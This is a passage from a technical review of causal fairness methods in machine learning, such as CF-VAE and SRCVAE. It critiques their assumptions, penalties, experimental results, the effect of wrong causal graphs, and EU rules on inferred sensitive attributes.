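This repairs the proof but keeps the premise, also used in the proof for CEVAE, that the model has recovered a distribution that includes the latent variables. Unlimited data would reveal the distribution of the recorded variables, but nobody records u_d or u_r. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, call identifiability a "critical barrier" to using causal definitions of fairness in practice.

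The premise assumes a lot, as a reversed version of the test-score equation shows. Let K be normally distributed around zero and independent of A. Suppose that X = 50 + K when A = 0, as before, but X = 60 − K when A = 1. Each group has the same distribution of scores as under the original equation, so both versions fit the data equally well, and the independence penalty is zero in both. But a person who scored 55 with A = 0 would score 65 with A = 1 under the original equation and 55 under the reversed one. Choosing between the two versions requires a further assumption, such as that greater ability raises the score in both groups. The same reversal works for the outcome, because its decoder also receives a.

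## A graph of concepts instead of measured features

DCEVAE needs an expert to judge whether the sensitive attribute causes each recorded feature. In *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023; preprint 2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues instead have the expert draw arrows between a few broad concepts, such as intelligence and career. They build these arrows into the Counterfactual Fairness Variational Autoencoder (CF-VAE). The first author, Ziqi Xu, is not the Xu who led the work on CFGAN.

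### Arrows between concepts

Each concept stands for a group of recorded features with similar meanings. In Xu and colleagues' example of predicting salaries, intelligence and career both affect salary, and intelligence also affects career, so the graph contains the arrow intelligence → career. An expert may be confident about this arrow without knowing whether occupation affects working hours or the reverse. The expert also has fewer pairs to consider. On the Adult data, the six features CF-VAE uses besides the sensitive ones form 15 pairs, while its three concepts form only three pairs.

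Xu and colleagues want people to draw the graph's arrows because the records contain the discrimination that the model is supposed to remove. An algorithm that learns a graph from the records looks for patterns of dependence. If employers kept women out of certain jobs, it would find that dependence but could not determine whether it was fair. But human judgement has its own biases. Someone who thinks that family background decides most careers would not accept intelligence → career as neutral domain knowledge. The experiments reused graphs from earlier papers, so the method has not been tested with experts who disagree.

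The concept graph also leaves out the sensitive attribute. In FairTrade and DCEVAE, the expert mainly had to specify what the attribute causes. In CF-VAE, the expert specifies only how the concepts affect one another, and the model assumes that the latent variables for all the concepts can be made independent of the attribute. For example, sex may well affect a person's career, but the "career" variable in CF-VAE is supposed to contain only the part that sex does not explain.

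Xu and colleagues compare their model with two fair autoencoders that have no causal graph, the Variational Fair Autoencoder (VFAE) of Louizos and colleagues and FFVAE. Elliot Creager, David Madras and others introduced FFVAE in 2019 in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*. It is designed to give each dimension of the latent code at most one meaning, so that users can decide later which groups to protect. They can also protect combinations of groups, which matters because a classifier that is fair to women overall may still be unfair to Black women over 60. *CAD-VAE* (2025), which also uses no graph, argues that strict independence is often unrealistic when the target and the sensitive attribute are naturally correlated. Its model stores what they share in a separate latent code.

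### How the matrix encodes the arrows

CF-VAE's encoder turns a person's features X into a latent vector Z with one number per concept. A matrix C contains the weights of the arrows, with a row for each cause and a column for each effect, and a zero means that there is no arrow. The model then computes

Z′ = (I − Cᵀ)⁻¹ Z

where I is the identity matrix. This is the solution of Z′ = CᵀZ′ + Z, which says that each concept equals the weighted sum of its causes plus a component of its own.

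For Adult, Xu and colleagues draw all three possible arrows, 1 → 2, 1 → 3 and 2 → 3, and set every weight to 1. The rows of C are (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), and the formula gives

- Z′₁ = Z₁
- Z′₂ = Z′₁ + Z₂ = Z₁ + Z₂
- Z′₃ = Z′₁ + Z′₂ + Z₃ = 2Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₃

A person with Z = (1, 0.5, −1) therefore has Z′ = (1, 1.5, 1.5). The first component contributes to the third concept twice, once directly and once through the second concept.

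However, the last line of Xu and colleagues' written equations for Adult is Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₃. This omits the route through the second concept, so it gives 0.5 instead of 1.5 for the same person. The matrix formula and the written equations describe different models, and it is unclear from the paper which one produced the results.

The weights are a further assumption, because training does not estimate their size or sign. A weight of 1 on an arrow means that raising the first concept by one unit raises the second by one unit. An expert could accept an arrow without accepting its strength or even its sign.

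It is also unclear how much the matrix constrains the model. The matrix is invertible, so Z′ contains the same information as Z, and an ordinary linear regression makes the same predictions from either. Each feature's decoder receives all of Z′, so the equations don't tie particular dimensions to particular groups of features. A decoder network can undo the mixing in its first layer, so a model with the arrows reversed could reproduce the records equally well.

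The matrix can still influence training through the prior. If the components of Z are independent standard normal variables, the formula gives the three concepts variances of 1, 2 and 6, and a correlation of 0.71 between the first two. The graph is therefore a preference about the shape of the latent space, although an expert might mistake it for a testable claim about intelligence and careers.

### The separate latent variable and the two penalties

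The sensitive attributes A have their own encoder and their own latent variable, Z_a. Training maximises

E[log p(A | Z_a) + log p(X | Z′)] − KL(q(Z_a | A) ‖ p(Z_a)) − KL(q(Z′ | X) ‖ p(Z′))

minus two penalties. The outcome Y does not appear, because Xu and colleagues want a representation that suits many later tasks, including ones that the organisation collecting the data cannot foresee. On Adult, A consists of race, age, sex and native country, so age, which caused trouble in FairTrade's graph, is here a sensitive attribute.

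The decoder for X takes neither A nor Z_a as input. As in CEVAE, maximizing the bound therefore favors storing the attribute's influence in the latent variable, and only a penalty could remove that influence.

The first penalty is the total correlation of Z, with a weight of 10. It makes the components of Z independent of one another before the matrix mixes them, so that any relation between the concepts comes from the graph. It does not make Z independent of A.

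That leaves the second penalty, which averages the cosine similarity of Z_a and Z′ over a batch of B people:

L = (1/B) Σ (Z_a · Z′) / (‖Z_a‖ ‖Z′‖)

A cosine of zero means that the two vectors are at right angles. Xu and colleagues treat this as a sign that they are close to independent, but it isn't enough. Suppose the encoders assign these vectors:

| Group | Z_a | Z′ |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
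| A = 1 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |

The cosine is zero for everyone, yet the sign of the second number in Z′ reveals each person's group.

Another problem with the formula is that minimising the average cosine pushes the vectors towards opposite directions, where the cosine is −1 and each vector determines the direction of the other. Xu and colleagues say they want a cosine near zero, so the printed formula probably lacks an absolute value or a square. Even with that correction, the penalty would not detect the dependence in the table.

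### The theorem and the missing input

Xu and colleagues prove that any predictor based on Z′ alone is counterfactually fair. In their graph, A and Z′ both cause some of the recorded features and the outcome. Every path between A and Z′ passes through a variable that two arrows on the path point into, such as X in A → X ← Z′. Sharing an effect does not make two causes dependent, so A and Z′ are independent in this graph, and Z′ is not a descendant of A. The result then follows from the lemma of Kusner and colleagues.

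In the proof, Z′ is a cause of the features X. In practice, the encoder computes Z′ from X before passing it to a predictor, so the arrow runs from X to Z′. If the attribute A affects X, there is a path A → X → Z′, and the computed Z′ is a descendant of A. Xu and colleagues address this mismatch by assuming "perfect representation learning", meaning that the encoder recovers the true hidden causes.

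The encoder cannot do this for the test score X = 50 + 10A + K, because it receives X but not A. A score of 65 means an ability of 15 if A = 0 and 5 if A = 1, and no function of the score alone can return both. Suppose ability is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and the groups are equally large. For a person with A = 0 and a score of 55, the two possible abilities, 5 and −5, are equally likely, so the best estimate is 0. With A = 1, the same person would score 65, and the best estimate would rise to about 7.7. A predictor based on the estimate therefore gives different predictions in the two cases, although the person's ability is 5 in both.

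More features can sometimes solve the problem. If a second test followed the equation X₂ = 50 + 5A + K, then K could be computed exactly as 2X₂ − X − 50, without knowing A. This requires the attribute to affect the two tests differently and the equations to have no noise. CF-VAE's bound does not push the encoder toward such a combination, because the model must reconstruct both scores, including the part that comes from A.

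Kusner and colleagues avoid the difficulty by inferring the background variables from both X and A. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, do the same and obtain a guarantee for a representation that also uses the descendant features. Their method has three steps:

1. Infer the background variables from the features, the attribute and a causal model.
2. Use the model to generate the person's features under every other value of the attribute.
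3. Combine the real and the generated features with a function that ignores their order, such as an average, and add the background variables.

The person who scored 55 would have scored 65 with A = 1, so the average is 60 and the ability K is 5. If A were 1, the real score would be 65 and the generated score 55, so the representation would still be (60, 5). Any predictor trained on this representation therefore makes the same prediction in both cases. In this example the average adds no information, since it is always 55 + K, but it may make the information easier for a predictor to use.

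Zuo and colleagues assume that the causal model is known, so their guarantee depends on that model being correct. When the background variables are hard to calculate, they suggest using a variational autoencoder to infer them from both the sensitive attribute and the features. CF-VAE's theorem needs an equally strong assumption, and its encoder receives less information. Generali Lince and colleagues, whose method also relies on an inferred ability, warn that bias may persist if that ability remains entangled with the sensitive attribute.

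### Results on the law-school and Adult data

Xu and colleagues trained ordinary predictors on the latent variables and compared them with predictors from VFAE, FFVAE and three older methods that alter the data. The "full" model uses all features, including the sensitive ones. The table gives the results for linear regression on the law-school data and logistic regression on Adult. The unfairness score measures how much predictions change when the sensitive attributes are inverted. For the law-school data it is the root mean squared change in the predicted grade, and for Adult it is the share of people whose prediction changes.

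| Model | Law school: error | Law school: unfairness | Adult: accuracy | Adult: predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.865 | 0.660 | 80.2% | 6.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.955 | 0.067 | 79.7% | 3.8% |
| Disparate Impact Remover | 0.943 | 0.060 | 80.0% | 3.5% |
| Optimized Preprocessing | 0.959 | 0.047 | 78.0% | 3.2% |
| VFAE | 0.932 | 0.035 | 78.5% | 6.2% |
| FFVAE | 0.933 | 0.032 | 78.5% | 6.2% |
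| CF-VAE | 0.931 | 0.013 | 80.1% | 3.1% |

On the law-school data, CF-VAE's unfairness score is less than half that of FFVAE, the best competing method. Its error differs from those of the other two autoencoders by an amount well within the reported spread of about 0.006, and is close to the 0.929 that Kusner and colleagues obtained from a single knowledge variable.

*Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (2023) reports that predicting the same grade for everyone gives an error of 0.952 on a subset of 20,412 students, so CF-VAE's error of 0.931 is not much better. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that CF-VAE keeps only about a quarter of the full model's advantage over a constant prediction. By the same comparison, Reweighting and Optimized Preprocessing do slightly worse than a constant prediction.

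The law-school result does not test the causal graph. Xu and colleagues use two concepts, one kind of knowledge behind GPA and another behind the LSAT, and draw no arrow between them. Every entry of C is therefore zero, (I − Cᵀ)⁻¹ is the identity matrix, and Z′ equals Z, so arrows between concepts cannot explain CF-VAE's lower unfairness score.

The choice of two unconnected concepts is debatable. Xu and colleagues say they follow the graph of Kusner and colleagues, but in the Level 2 version of that graph, one knowledge variable affects both GPA and LSAT. CF-VAE has two concepts instead, and the total-correlation penalty pushes them to be independent, even though GPA and LSAT presumably reflect some of the same abilities. *FairPFN* (2025), which presents another fair-prediction model, adds an arrow from GPA to LSAT because students earn their GPA first. An expert who thought CF-VAE's two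 concepts were linked in the same way would give that link a non-zero weight in C.

On Adult the matrix is not zero, and CF-VAE is only 0.1 percentage points less accurate than the full model. VFAE and FFVAE lose 1.7 points, and their predictions change about twice as often as CF-VAE's. But the older methods come closer to CF-VAE. With Optimized Preprocessing, 3.2% of predictions change, against 3.1% with CF-VAE, and the Disparate Impact Remover is 80.0% accurate. When the predictor is a neural network, 2.4% of predictions change with CF-VAE and 2.5% with VFAE, a difference smaller than the spread of either result.

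The Adult fairness test includes only 10,000 women with low incomes, so it doesn't measure fairness for men or high earners. Xu and colleagues set aside 30% of the records, about 13,600, to test accuracy, and roughly a third of those belong to women. If the split was random, more than half of the women in the fairness test must come from the records used to train the autoencoder.

### An ablation that adds two things at once

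The most direct evidence for the graph comes from simulated data. Xu and colleagues started with a plain autoencoder and added the parts of CF-VAE step by step. The errors and unfairness scores below are again for linear regression.

| Model | Error | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Full model with all features | 0.078 | 0.102 |
| VFAE | 0.126 | 0.006 |
| CF-VAE without causal constraints or penalties | 0.125 | 0.007 |
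| With causal constraints and total-correlation penalty | 0.109 | 0.003 |
| Complete CF-VAE, with cosine penalty | 0.109 | 0.002 |

The error falls from 0.125 to 0.109, which recovers about a third of the accuracy lost relative to the full model. Xu and colleagues credit the causal constraints, but the same step also introduces the total-correlation penalty. They don't report results for a model with the penalty and a matrix of zeros, which would have separated the two effects. They also don't report results for a model with the wrong arrows, so it is unclear whether the experts' knowledge matters or whether any mixing of the latent variables helps.

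The cosine penalty is the only part of the method designed to keep the sensitive attribute out of Z′, but adding it barely changes the unfairness score. The score falls from 0.003 to 0.002 for linear regression and from 0.071 to 0.070 for a neural network, and rises from 0.004 to 0.005 for a third predictor.

### What flipping the recorded attribute measures

Xu and colleagues write that no metric exists for counterfactual fairness, because real data contain no counterfactuals. Instead, they use what they call a *situation test*. For each person, they create a counterpart with the sensitive attributes inverted, give both to the model, and compare the predictions. In describing the test, they don't mention changing GPA, LSAT scores or any other feature that the attributes may have affected.

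Such a test resembles experiments that change only the name on a job application, like the one by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan that *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* discusses. Counterfactual fairness is different because it also considers how the person's education and grades would have differed if they had belonged to another demographic group.

The two questions can have opposite answers for each college in the test-score example. The college that admits people by their score doesn't use A, so it passes the flip test even though its rule is not counterfactually fair. The college that admits people by their ability has a counterfactually fair rule but fails the test. If the tester flips A and leaves the score at 55, this college infers an ability of −5 instead of 5 and changes its prediction.

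Tests that also change the features can detect the unfairness of a rule based on the score. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* assumes the Level 2 law-school model is true, generates each student's GPA and LSAT under other races, and measures the distance between the resulting distributions of predictions. The distance is 65.7 for a predictor that uses race, 10.1 for one that only omits race, and 0.019 for one that predicts from the inferred knowledge variable. If the test changed race but left GPA and LSAT fixed, the predictor that omits race would score exactly zero. Such a test depends on the assumed model, but it at least measures what the definition of counterfactual fairness describes.

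According to the paper's equations, CF-VAE should also score exactly zero when only A is flipped, because neither the encoder for X nor the final predictor receives A. The reported scores are small but not zero, possibly because the latent variable is randomly sampled again or because of a step the paper does not describe. In either case, a low score cannot show that Z′ is free of the sensitive attribute.

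The ablation supports this reading. Without any penalty, CF-VAE has no mechanism for removing the attribute from its latent variable, yet linear regression on that variable scores 0.007, against 0.102 for the full model. With a neural network as the predictor, the version without penalties scores 0.105, close to the full model's 0.106, although that network does not receive the attribute either. Because these data are simulated, Xu and colleagues could have used the simulation's equations to generate each person's true counterfactual features, and used those instead of the flip.

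## Recovering a sensitive attribute that was never recorded

All the models described so far need each person's sex, race or ethnicity during training, but many organisations do not have this information. A European car insurer, for example, may not ask customers about their origin or religion. Its prices can still discriminate by proxy, such as through a car's colour and model combined with the driver's occupation.

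*Fairness without the sensitive attribute via Causal Variational Autoencoder* (Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, 2021) proposed the Sensitive Retrieval Causal Variational Autoencoder (SRCVAE) for cases where the sensitive attribute was never recorded. Two of the three researchers work at the insurer AXA. A revised version of the paper appeared at IJCAI in 2022.

SRCVAE uses the causal graph to learn a latent variable that should contain as much information about the sensitive attribute as possible. This variable stands in for the missing column while a separate predictor learns to make decisions that do not depend on it. FairTrade, DCEVAE and CF-VAE instead each learn a latent variable that should contain no information about the sensitive attribute.

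Grari and colleagues aim for equal treatment of groups instead of counterfactual fairness, so they don't need to estimate what a person's record would look like if that person's sex were different. This makes their results easier to check than those of the earlier models, because researchers can take public data that include the attribute, hide it during training, and then compare predictions across the actual groups.

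### A graph with the attribute missing

As with DCEVAE, an expert sorts the recorded features into descendants of the attribute, x_d, and non-descendants, x_r (x_c in the paper). On Adult, with sex as the missing attribute A, the sorting is also the same as DCEVAE's, with race, age and native country as the non-descendants. The descendants are education, occupation, type of employer, working hours, marital status and family relationship. The graph has these arrows:

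- from A to x_d and to the outcome y, which is income
- from x_r to x_d and to y
- from x_d to y

No arrow connects A and x_r. Unlike DCEVAE's graph, this one allows age to affect education and marital status.

The method infers the missing attribute by elimination. In the graph, the descendant features have two sources, the non-descendants and the missing attribute. If the missing attribute is sex, then after a model accounts for what race, age and native country explain about a person's job and income, the remainder should come from sex.

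In practice the remainder also contains every other unrecorded influence. Grari and colleagues give the example of a version of Adult without race. The reconstruction of sex would then also pick up information about race, and a single yes-or-no variable would mix the two into one noisy guess. They therefore replace the binary attribute with a latent variable z that has several continuous dimensions. In the revised graph, z causes A, x_d and y. The arrow from z to A represents only the hope that z contains all the information in A, not a claim that something in z determines a person's sex.

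### Learning the stand-in

The decoder follows the graph:

p(x_r, x_d, y | z) = p(x_r) p(x_d | x_r, z) p(y | x_r, x_d, z)

The factor p(x_r) does not contain z, because the stand-in should have nothing to do with the non-descendants. One network produces the descendant features from x_r and z, and another produces the outcome from x_r, x_d and z. The encoder q(z | x_r, x_d, y) receives the whole record, including the outcome. This gives the bound

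log p(x_r, x_d, y) ≥ E[log p(x_d, y | x_r, z)] + log p(x_r) − KL(q(z | x_r, x_d, y) ‖ p(z))

The term log p(x_r) does not depend on z, so it can be left out of training. As in the hospital model, Grari and colleagues replace the KL term with the maximum mean discrepancy between the prior and the latent values pooled across all people.

The encoder can use the outcome because z is needed only to train the predictor. Once in use, the predictor receives only x_r and x_d, so it doesn't need a new applicant's outcome, which nobody knows yet.

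The decoder already receives x_r, so storing the same information in z adds little. In principle, this should keep age, race and native country out of z, the stand-in for the sensitive attribute. It did not do so in the experiments, so Grari and colleagues added an independence penalty.

### Maximal correlation

The penalty uses the *Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi maximal correlation* (HGR). For two variables U and V, it is the largest ordinary correlation that any transformations f and g can produce:

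HGR(U, V) = max corr(f(U), g(V)), over all functions f and g with finite, non-zero variance

The HGR coefficient is 0 if U and V are independent and 1 if they are strictly dependent. Unlike ordinary correlation, it detects nonlinear relations. Suppose U is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and V = U². The ordinary correlation is zero, because V is as high for −1 as for 1. But with f(U) = U² and g(V) = V, the transformed variables are identical, so the HGR is 1. U and V can also have several dimensions, so the HGR can measure the dependence between z and a set of features.

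Nobody can try every function, so Grari and colleagues train two neural networks as f and g. For each batch of records, the program rescales both outputs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, multiplies them and averages the products. Training adjusts the networks to maximize this average. If training doesn't find the right functions, the estimate can miss a real dependence.

The autoencoder minimises

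−E[log p(x_d, y | x_r, z)] + λ_mmd MMD(q(z), p(z)) + λ_inf HGR(x_r, z)

while f and g maximise the HGR estimate. They take several training steps for each step of the autoencoder, so that the estimate keeps up with the changing latent variable. Grari and colleagues print the MMD term with the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since that version would reward latent values that are far from the prior.

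SRCVAE's penalty makes z independent of the non-descendant features. SRCVAE could not use DCEVAE's penalty, which makes a latent variable independent of the sensitive attribute, because calculating that dependence requires recorded values of the attribute.

### Training a predictor against the stand-in

The second stage trains a predictor h(x) that uses all the recorded features. For demographic parity, it minimises

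prediction error + λ_DP HGR(h(x), z)

Two new networks estimate the HGR and are trained against the predictor in the same way. Since the encoder returns a distribution, the program draws 200 values of z for each person. A higher λ_DP makes the predictions less dependent on the stand-in, but usually somewhat less accurate.

The same method can aim for *equalized odds*, which requires a classifier to make both kinds of error equally often in each group. On Adult, men and women with low incomes should have the same chance of a wrong prediction of a high income, and men and women with high incomes should have the same chance of a wrong prediction of a low one:

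P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds allows predictions to differ between groups when the true outcomes explain the difference. A perfect classifier always satisfies it because it makes no errors. On the Adult dataset, the same classifier would fail demographic parity badly, because the actual share of high earners among women is 36% of the share among men.

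To obtain equalized odds, Grari and colleagues split the training records by outcome and give each part its own penalty:

prediction error + λ₀ HGR(h(x), z) among people with y = 0 + λ₁ HGR(h(x), z) among people with y = 1

The λ₀ term reduces the difference in false positive rates, and the λ₁ term reduces the difference in false negative rates. The reported metric, *disparate mistreatment*, is the sum of the two differences and is zero for a classifier that satisfies equalized odds.

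### What else the stand-in contains

The latent variable z represents whatever outside x_r affects the descendant features and the outcome, including talent, family wealth and any other hidden common cause. Nothing in the training data identifies it as sex. If the missing attribute were religion, an expert might well sort the columns of Adult in the same way, and the autoencoder would learn the same z and the predictor would make the same decisions.

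A predictor that is independent of z may therefore lose useful information. Take again the two test scores X₁ = 50 + 10A + K and X₂ = 50 + 5A + K, with no non-descendant features. An employer who knows A during training can find a formula that recovers ability K, which is independent of A. SRCVAE has to reconstruct both scores from z, so z must contain both A and K. Every function of the scores is then a function of z, so the only predictor fully independent of z gives everyone the same prediction.

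The outcome is less extreme with real data, because z has few dimensions and the penalties have limited weights. The predictor's accuracy then depends on how much information about ability, effort and experience stays out of z, which neither penalty controls directly.

### Results on Adult

Grari and colleagues first tested whether the penalty keeps non-descendant features out of z. The estimated HGR between z and the group of race, age and native country fell from 81.7% without the penalty to 22.6% with λ_inf at 0.2. In t-SNE plots of z, men and women overlapped heavily without the penalty and separated much more clearly with it.

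The plot supports the idea of recovery by elimination, but Grari and colleagues do not report how accurately z predicts sex, which they could have measured with a simple classifier. Adult is also an easy case because its relationship column has the values "husband" and "wife", which reveal the sex of most married people living with their spouse. An insurer trying to recover a customer's religion would rarely have such a column.

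They then trained the predictor for demographic parity. With λ_DP at 0, the p-rule (the ratio of the groups' rates of favourable predictions) was 29.5%, below the 36% in the actual incomes, so the uncorrected model exaggerated the gap. With λ_DP at 0.5, the p-rule rose to 83.1% and accuracy fell slightly. The predictor did this without receiving anyone's recorded sex, which is strong evidence that z captured much of the relevant information on this dataset.

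The result is sensitive to the weight of the penalty, λ_DP. In a second chart in the paper, the p-rule is 31.8% at a weight of 0, 70.4% at 0.45 and 88.3% at 0.50, so raising the weight by 0.05 takes the model from clearly failing the 80% rule to passing it. The other chart gives a p-rule of 83.1% at 0.50, perhaps because the two charts show different training runs.

Grari and colleagues can see these differences because they have the sex column. An organisation without it cannot calculate a p-rule and would not know whether 0.45 or 0.50 was enough. It could measure the HGR between its predictions and z, but an HGR value does not correspond to a particular p-rule.

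### Comparison with other methods

Grari and colleagues compared SRCVAE with four methods that also work without the attribute:

- **ProxyFairness** reduces the dependence of predictions on recorded features that are likely to correlate with the attribute.
- **FairRF** does the same for a list of related features chosen in advance.
- **FairBalance** groups similar records into clusters and rebalances the data within them.
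- **ARL** (adversarially reweighted learning) tries to improve accuracy for the worst-off group without knowing who belongs to it.

The comparison also included a model trained with access to the true attribute, as an upper limit. It used the Adult dataset and Default, a dataset for predicting credit defaults. Each method was run five times, with 80% of the records for training and 20% for testing. Only the tests of equalized odds included ARL.

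The model with the true attribute performed best throughout. SRCVAE came next on both datasets and for both fairness goals. It was more accurate than its rivals at the same level of fairness, except at some very low levels. Grari and colleagues give these results only as curves.

The advantage was larger on Default, where the link between the recorded features and the attribute is less obvious. Grari and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the causal graph appears crucial there. This explanation is plausible because methods that depend on a strongly correlated feature get little information from such data. But Default also has less unfairness to remove. Its demographic parity chart covers p-rules of roughly 80% to 90%, while the range on Adult starts at about 40% or lower.

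SRCVAE needs an expert to sort every feature, FairRF needs a list of features related to the sensitive attribute, and ARL needs neither. Part of SRCVAE's lead may therefore come from the extra information, although an organisation that can supply it has good reason to do so.

The results also depend on the number of dimensions in z, for which Grari and colleagues tried 1, 3 and 5. On Adult, 5 dimensions gave the highest accuracy at every level of the p-rule, while in the 2021 version, 3 gave the best results on Default. They attribute this to better generalisation when the penalty is applied in a larger space. Another possible reason is that a single dimension must mix sex with other hidden influences, so the predictor loses more useful information for the same gain in fairness.

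### Eight wrong graphs

The 2022 version adds a test of what happens when the expert makes mistakes. Grari and colleagues changed how the features in the Adult dataset were sorted in eight ways and repeated the experiment for demographic parity. The right-hand column gives the expected effect on z, based on their description of the method.

| Scenario | Change | Expected effect on the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
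| S1 | drop race | race can leak in |
| S2 | drop age | age can leak in |
| S3 | drop education | fewer clues to sex |
| S4 | drop working hours | fewer clues to sex |
| S5 | swap race and education | race can leak in, and clues from education disappear |
| S6 | swap age and working hours | age can leak in, and clues from hours disappear |
| S7 | list age as a descendant | age can leak in |
| S8 | list working hours as a non-descendant | clues from hours disappear |

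SRCVAE performed at least about as well as the best competing method in every scenario. Grari and colleagues attribute this to z having several dimensions, which lets it hold information about sex even when information about age or race leaks in.

If the expert wrongly lists age as a descendant of sex, z may store age, and the predictor then learns to ignore age as well as sex. This wastes information but does not favour men or women. If the expert wrongly lists working hours as a non-descendant, the penalty pushes everything related to hours out of z, so the predictor can use hours freely, including whatever they reveal about sex.

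Grari and colleagues therefore advise an expert who needs to guarantee fairness to list a doubtful feature as a descendant. Helwegen and colleagues gave similar advice for FairTrade. But if an expert doubted every feature, x_r would be empty, z would represent the whole record, and the predictor could hardly use any of it.

The test covers only mild errors. Each scenario changes one or two of the nine features, and none changes marital status or relationship, the features that reveal most about sex. If an expert listed relationship as a non-descendant, the penalty would remove the difference between husbands and wives from z, but the predictor could still use that difference. Pijpers and Boeters's school graph and the dispute over marital status in DCEVAE suggest that real disagreements can concern features this important.

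The result also weakens the case for the graph. If SRCVAE performs well on Adult after features move to the other side of the graph, their exact placement cannot explain much of its advantage there. Grari and colleagues ran the eight scenarios only on Adult, so they did not test the graph this way on Default, the only dataset for which they call it crucial.

### The theorem and its condition

A theorem supports the advice about doubtful features. If the attribute A is one of the components of Z, then for any prediction Ŷ,

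HGR(Ŷ, Z) ≥ HGR(Ŷ, A)

The HGR with Z is the highest correlation that any function of Z can reach. Those functions include the ones that use only A, so the HGR with Z is at least as high as the HGR with A. A predictor that is nearly independent of Z is therefore at least as close to independent of A, whatever else Z contains. The same holds within each outcome group, so the result also covers equalized odds.

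The guarantee is weaker than it may look when the penalty does not reach zero. Suppose the groups are equally large and 20% of people receive a favourable prediction. An HGR of 0.1 between prediction and attribute would still allow rates of 24% in one group and 16% in the other, a ratio of 67%, which fails the 80% rule.

The theorem assumes that z contains the true attribute, which nobody can check when the attribute is missing. If the encoder returned random numbers, z would have an HGR of zero with every predictor, including one that reproduced each person's sex exactly. The reconstruction terms discourage such an encoder, but they do not ensure that z stores sex rather than some other influence on education and income.

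The independence penalty can conflict with the condition. If z contained sex and were independent of age, sex would also have to be independent of age, so z cannot meet both requirements in a dataset where the women are younger than the men. A predictor could then favour older people, and so men, without depending on z at all. This might satisfy counterfactual fairness, because sex does not cause age, but it would violate demographic parity.

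### Inferred attributes under EU law

EU law may treat a latent variable that stands in for a sensitive attribute as sensitive data itself. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health or other "special categories". In August 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly. A latent variable built to capture ethnicity could well qualify, although the case concerned published declarations about officials and their partners, not unlabelled numbers. Sex and age are not special categories, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that even a lender's inference that a customer is a woman is personal data, and that making it counts as processing. Meanwhile,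 the EU has loosened the rules on using the real attribute. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process special categories to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, extends this exception to organisations that use such systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, other data (including synthetic or anonymised data) must be insufficient, and the organisation must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. Changes to the GDPR itself are still under negotiation. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the member states agreed their position in October, and the European Parliament should have its own in February.

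An organisation that qualifies for the exception could ask a sample of customers for the attribute, measure how well z predicts it, and choose λ_DP from the real differences between groups. It would have to justify collecting even this sample. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) points out that outside researchers could later show that other data, such as census records, would have been enough.

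## What happens to the fairness result when the graph is wrong

SRCVAE performed well with eight wrong graphs, but Grari and colleagues judged it by demographic parity, which anyone with the group labels can measure without a graph. Checking counterfactual fairness does require a graph, because it depends on what the sensitive attribute causes. Two graphs that fit the same records equally well can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a decision rule is counterfactually fair.

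### One gap, two explanations

Take the test score X = 50 + 10A + K again. Suppose the two groups are equally large and ability K is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Scores then average 50 in the group with A = 0 and 60 in the group with A = 1, with the same spread in both.

Now suppose instead that A has no effect on the score. A hidden confounder C, such as the prosperity of the region a person's family comes from, influences both the person's ethnic group and the person's schooling:

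- C comes with equal probability from one of two normal distributions, with means 0 and 10 and a standard deviation of 6.
- P(A = 1 | C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(10C − 50)/36))
- X = 50 + C + K′, where K′ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 8.

By Bayes' rule, C averages 0 among people with A = 0 and 10 among people with A = 1, with a standard deviation of 6 in each group. Adding K′ gives scores that average 50 and 60, with a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10. The original equation produces exactly the same distribution, so no number of records of A and X can show which explanation is right.

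If A causes the score, the person with A = 0 and a score of 55 would have scored 65 with A = 1, but if C causes both A and the score, they would still have scored 55. One college might use the raw score, while another first subtracts ten points from everyone with A = 1.

| Admission rule | If A causes the score | If C causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score of at least 60 | unfair: 55 becomes 65 | fair: 55 stays 55 |
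| Adjusted score of at least 50 | fair: 55 stays 55 | unfair: 55 becomes 45 |

If A causes the score, the college has to remove the ten points. If C causes both A and the score, the raw score is already counterfactually fair, and removing the ten points introduces discrimination. Mixtures of the two fit the data equally well. A could add five points and C the other five, or A could add 20 points while C subtracts 10.

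The college could settle the matter by recording C and comparing people from equally prosperous regions, who would show no gap unless A affects the score. It would also have to decide whether C is separate from the attribute. Helwegen and colleagues would add the mother's ethnicity to the set of sensitive attributes because it influences a person's own, but they accept that other influences on the attribute may not be sensitive. If C belonged in that set, switching the whole set could change the score even without an arrow from A.

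### A missing arrow, a false arrow and a hidden confounder

If the graph lacks an arrow from A to a feature that A affects, the predictor uses that feature without restriction, and the effect of A passes into the prediction. An audit based on the same graph will miss this, because flipping A leaves the score at 55 and the decision unchanged. The audit then reports that the rule is fair.

The harm from a false arrow depends on whether the method ignores the feature or corrects it. A predictor that ignores the feature loses accuracy but stays fair, while a method that corrects it can become unfair, like the college that subtracts ten points. An autoencoder whose encoder receives A makes this kind of correction whenever the feature correlates with A. It learns the ten-point gap, attributes it to A, and infers an ability of 5 or −5 from the same score of 55, depending on the person's group. FairTrade's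 encoder receives ethnicity, so listing a correlated feature such as age as an effect of ethnicity may cause unfairness as well as the loss of efficiency that Helwegen and colleagues expected.

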